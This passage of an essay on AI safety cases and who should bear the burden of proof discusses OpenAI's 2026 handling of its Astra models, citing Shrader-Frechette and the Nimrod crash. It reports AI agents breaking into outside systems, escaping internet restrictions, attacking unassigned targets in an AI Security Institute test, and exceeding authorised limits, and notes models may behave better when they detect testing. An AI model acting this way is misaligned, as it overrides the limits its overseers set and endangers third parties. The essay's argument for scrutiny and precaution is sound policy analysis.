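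In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training runs continue. A check before release would have come too late to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, because those agents were internal. A safety case would have made it harder to overlook the agents that reached the internet in late May. Their escape would have contradicted a central claim in any safety case for the July tests, so under a rule like the one OpenAI proposed, the work should have stopped until somebody repaired the safety case.

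But people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. An AI developer under pressure to launch has similar reasons to find its own safety case convincing.

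Who reviews a safety case therefore matters as much as who writes it. On Shrader-Frechette's view, the public should pay for rival experts to challenge it, and people with no stake in the launch should decide whether it is sound. Those deciding would also have to agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable, a question of values that the developer's engineers have no special authority to answer.

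### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI has twice taken on part of the burden of proof. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work didn't meet strengthened controls.

OpenAI's tests couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, so the company acted without waiting for confirmation. A company that presumed its model harmless would have waited. In statistical terms, OpenAI accepted a higher chance of a false alarm to reduce the chance of missing a real danger, which is the choice Shrader-Frechette recommends when the public's safety is at stake.

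The precaution affected how OpenAI released Astra more than whether it did. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Whether these restrictions are enough depends on safeguards that OpenAI designed and assessed itself.

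An outside test published on 28 September gives some reason for caution. The UK government's AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber filters on a pre-release version of Astra and put the model in a simulated network. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows how much depends on the filters, but because they are there to stop such behaviour, it doesn't show that customers' copies of Astra will do the same. The public learned of the result more than three weeks after the release began.

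The second decision went further. On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI carried the burden of proof in this case, since it gave up the release, at least for the time being, when it failed to show that the model was safe enough.

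Shelving a release protects customers and the people they might attack. It does less for third parties, who can be harmed by a model that is never released. OpenAI had partly dealt with this a few days earlier, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The people at risk have no say in that judgment and can't inspect the evidence for it, and nothing obliges OpenAI to decide the same way next time.

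### Can anyone prove that AI is safe?

Developers can object that no one could meet this burden, because no one can prove that a system will never do harm. The objection has some basis in statistics. If a model completes independent test tasks without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of tasks. A thousand clean tests would rule out a rate above 3 in 1,000. Hundreds of millions of people use these products every week, so even rare failures matter, but ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model might behave better if it can tell that it is being tested.

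The calculation is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one against requiring developers to justify the risk. Drug companies can't prove that a drug will never harm anyone either. The FDA asks them for good evidence that the benefits outweigh the dangers, and lets them begin with a few volunteers. An AI developer can likewise limit the harm a failure could do, for example by keeping a model away from the internet, so that its case doesn't depend on the model never failing. The standard shouldn't be impossibly high, because people may also die because of delay if advanced AI would cure diseases. But if a developer can't produce good evidence even for a limited test, that is some evidence of danger, and it doesn't excuse the developer from the requirement.

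The other common objection is that if one company holds back, its rivals will go ahead. The change in Anthropic's policy suggests that developers take this seriously, and OpenAI's framework lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company that stops alone may lose its business without making anyone safer. Shrader-Frechette accepted a similar point about asbestos manufacturers and concluded that governments should bind all competitors at once, as the Statement on Superintelligence would have them do. The objection is a good reason for common rules but not for having no rules, because every company could say the same about the others, and then no company would have to justify the risks it imposes.

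A careful developer might still claim that the public is safer if it stays in the race. Suppose its system would have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's would have a 10 percent chance. If the careful company launches first and the rival gives up, the risk falls from 10 percent to 2. If both launch, and the two risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe rises to almost 12 percent. The claim depends on whether the careful company replaces its rival or joins it, and the company that wants to impose the additional risk should have to show which.
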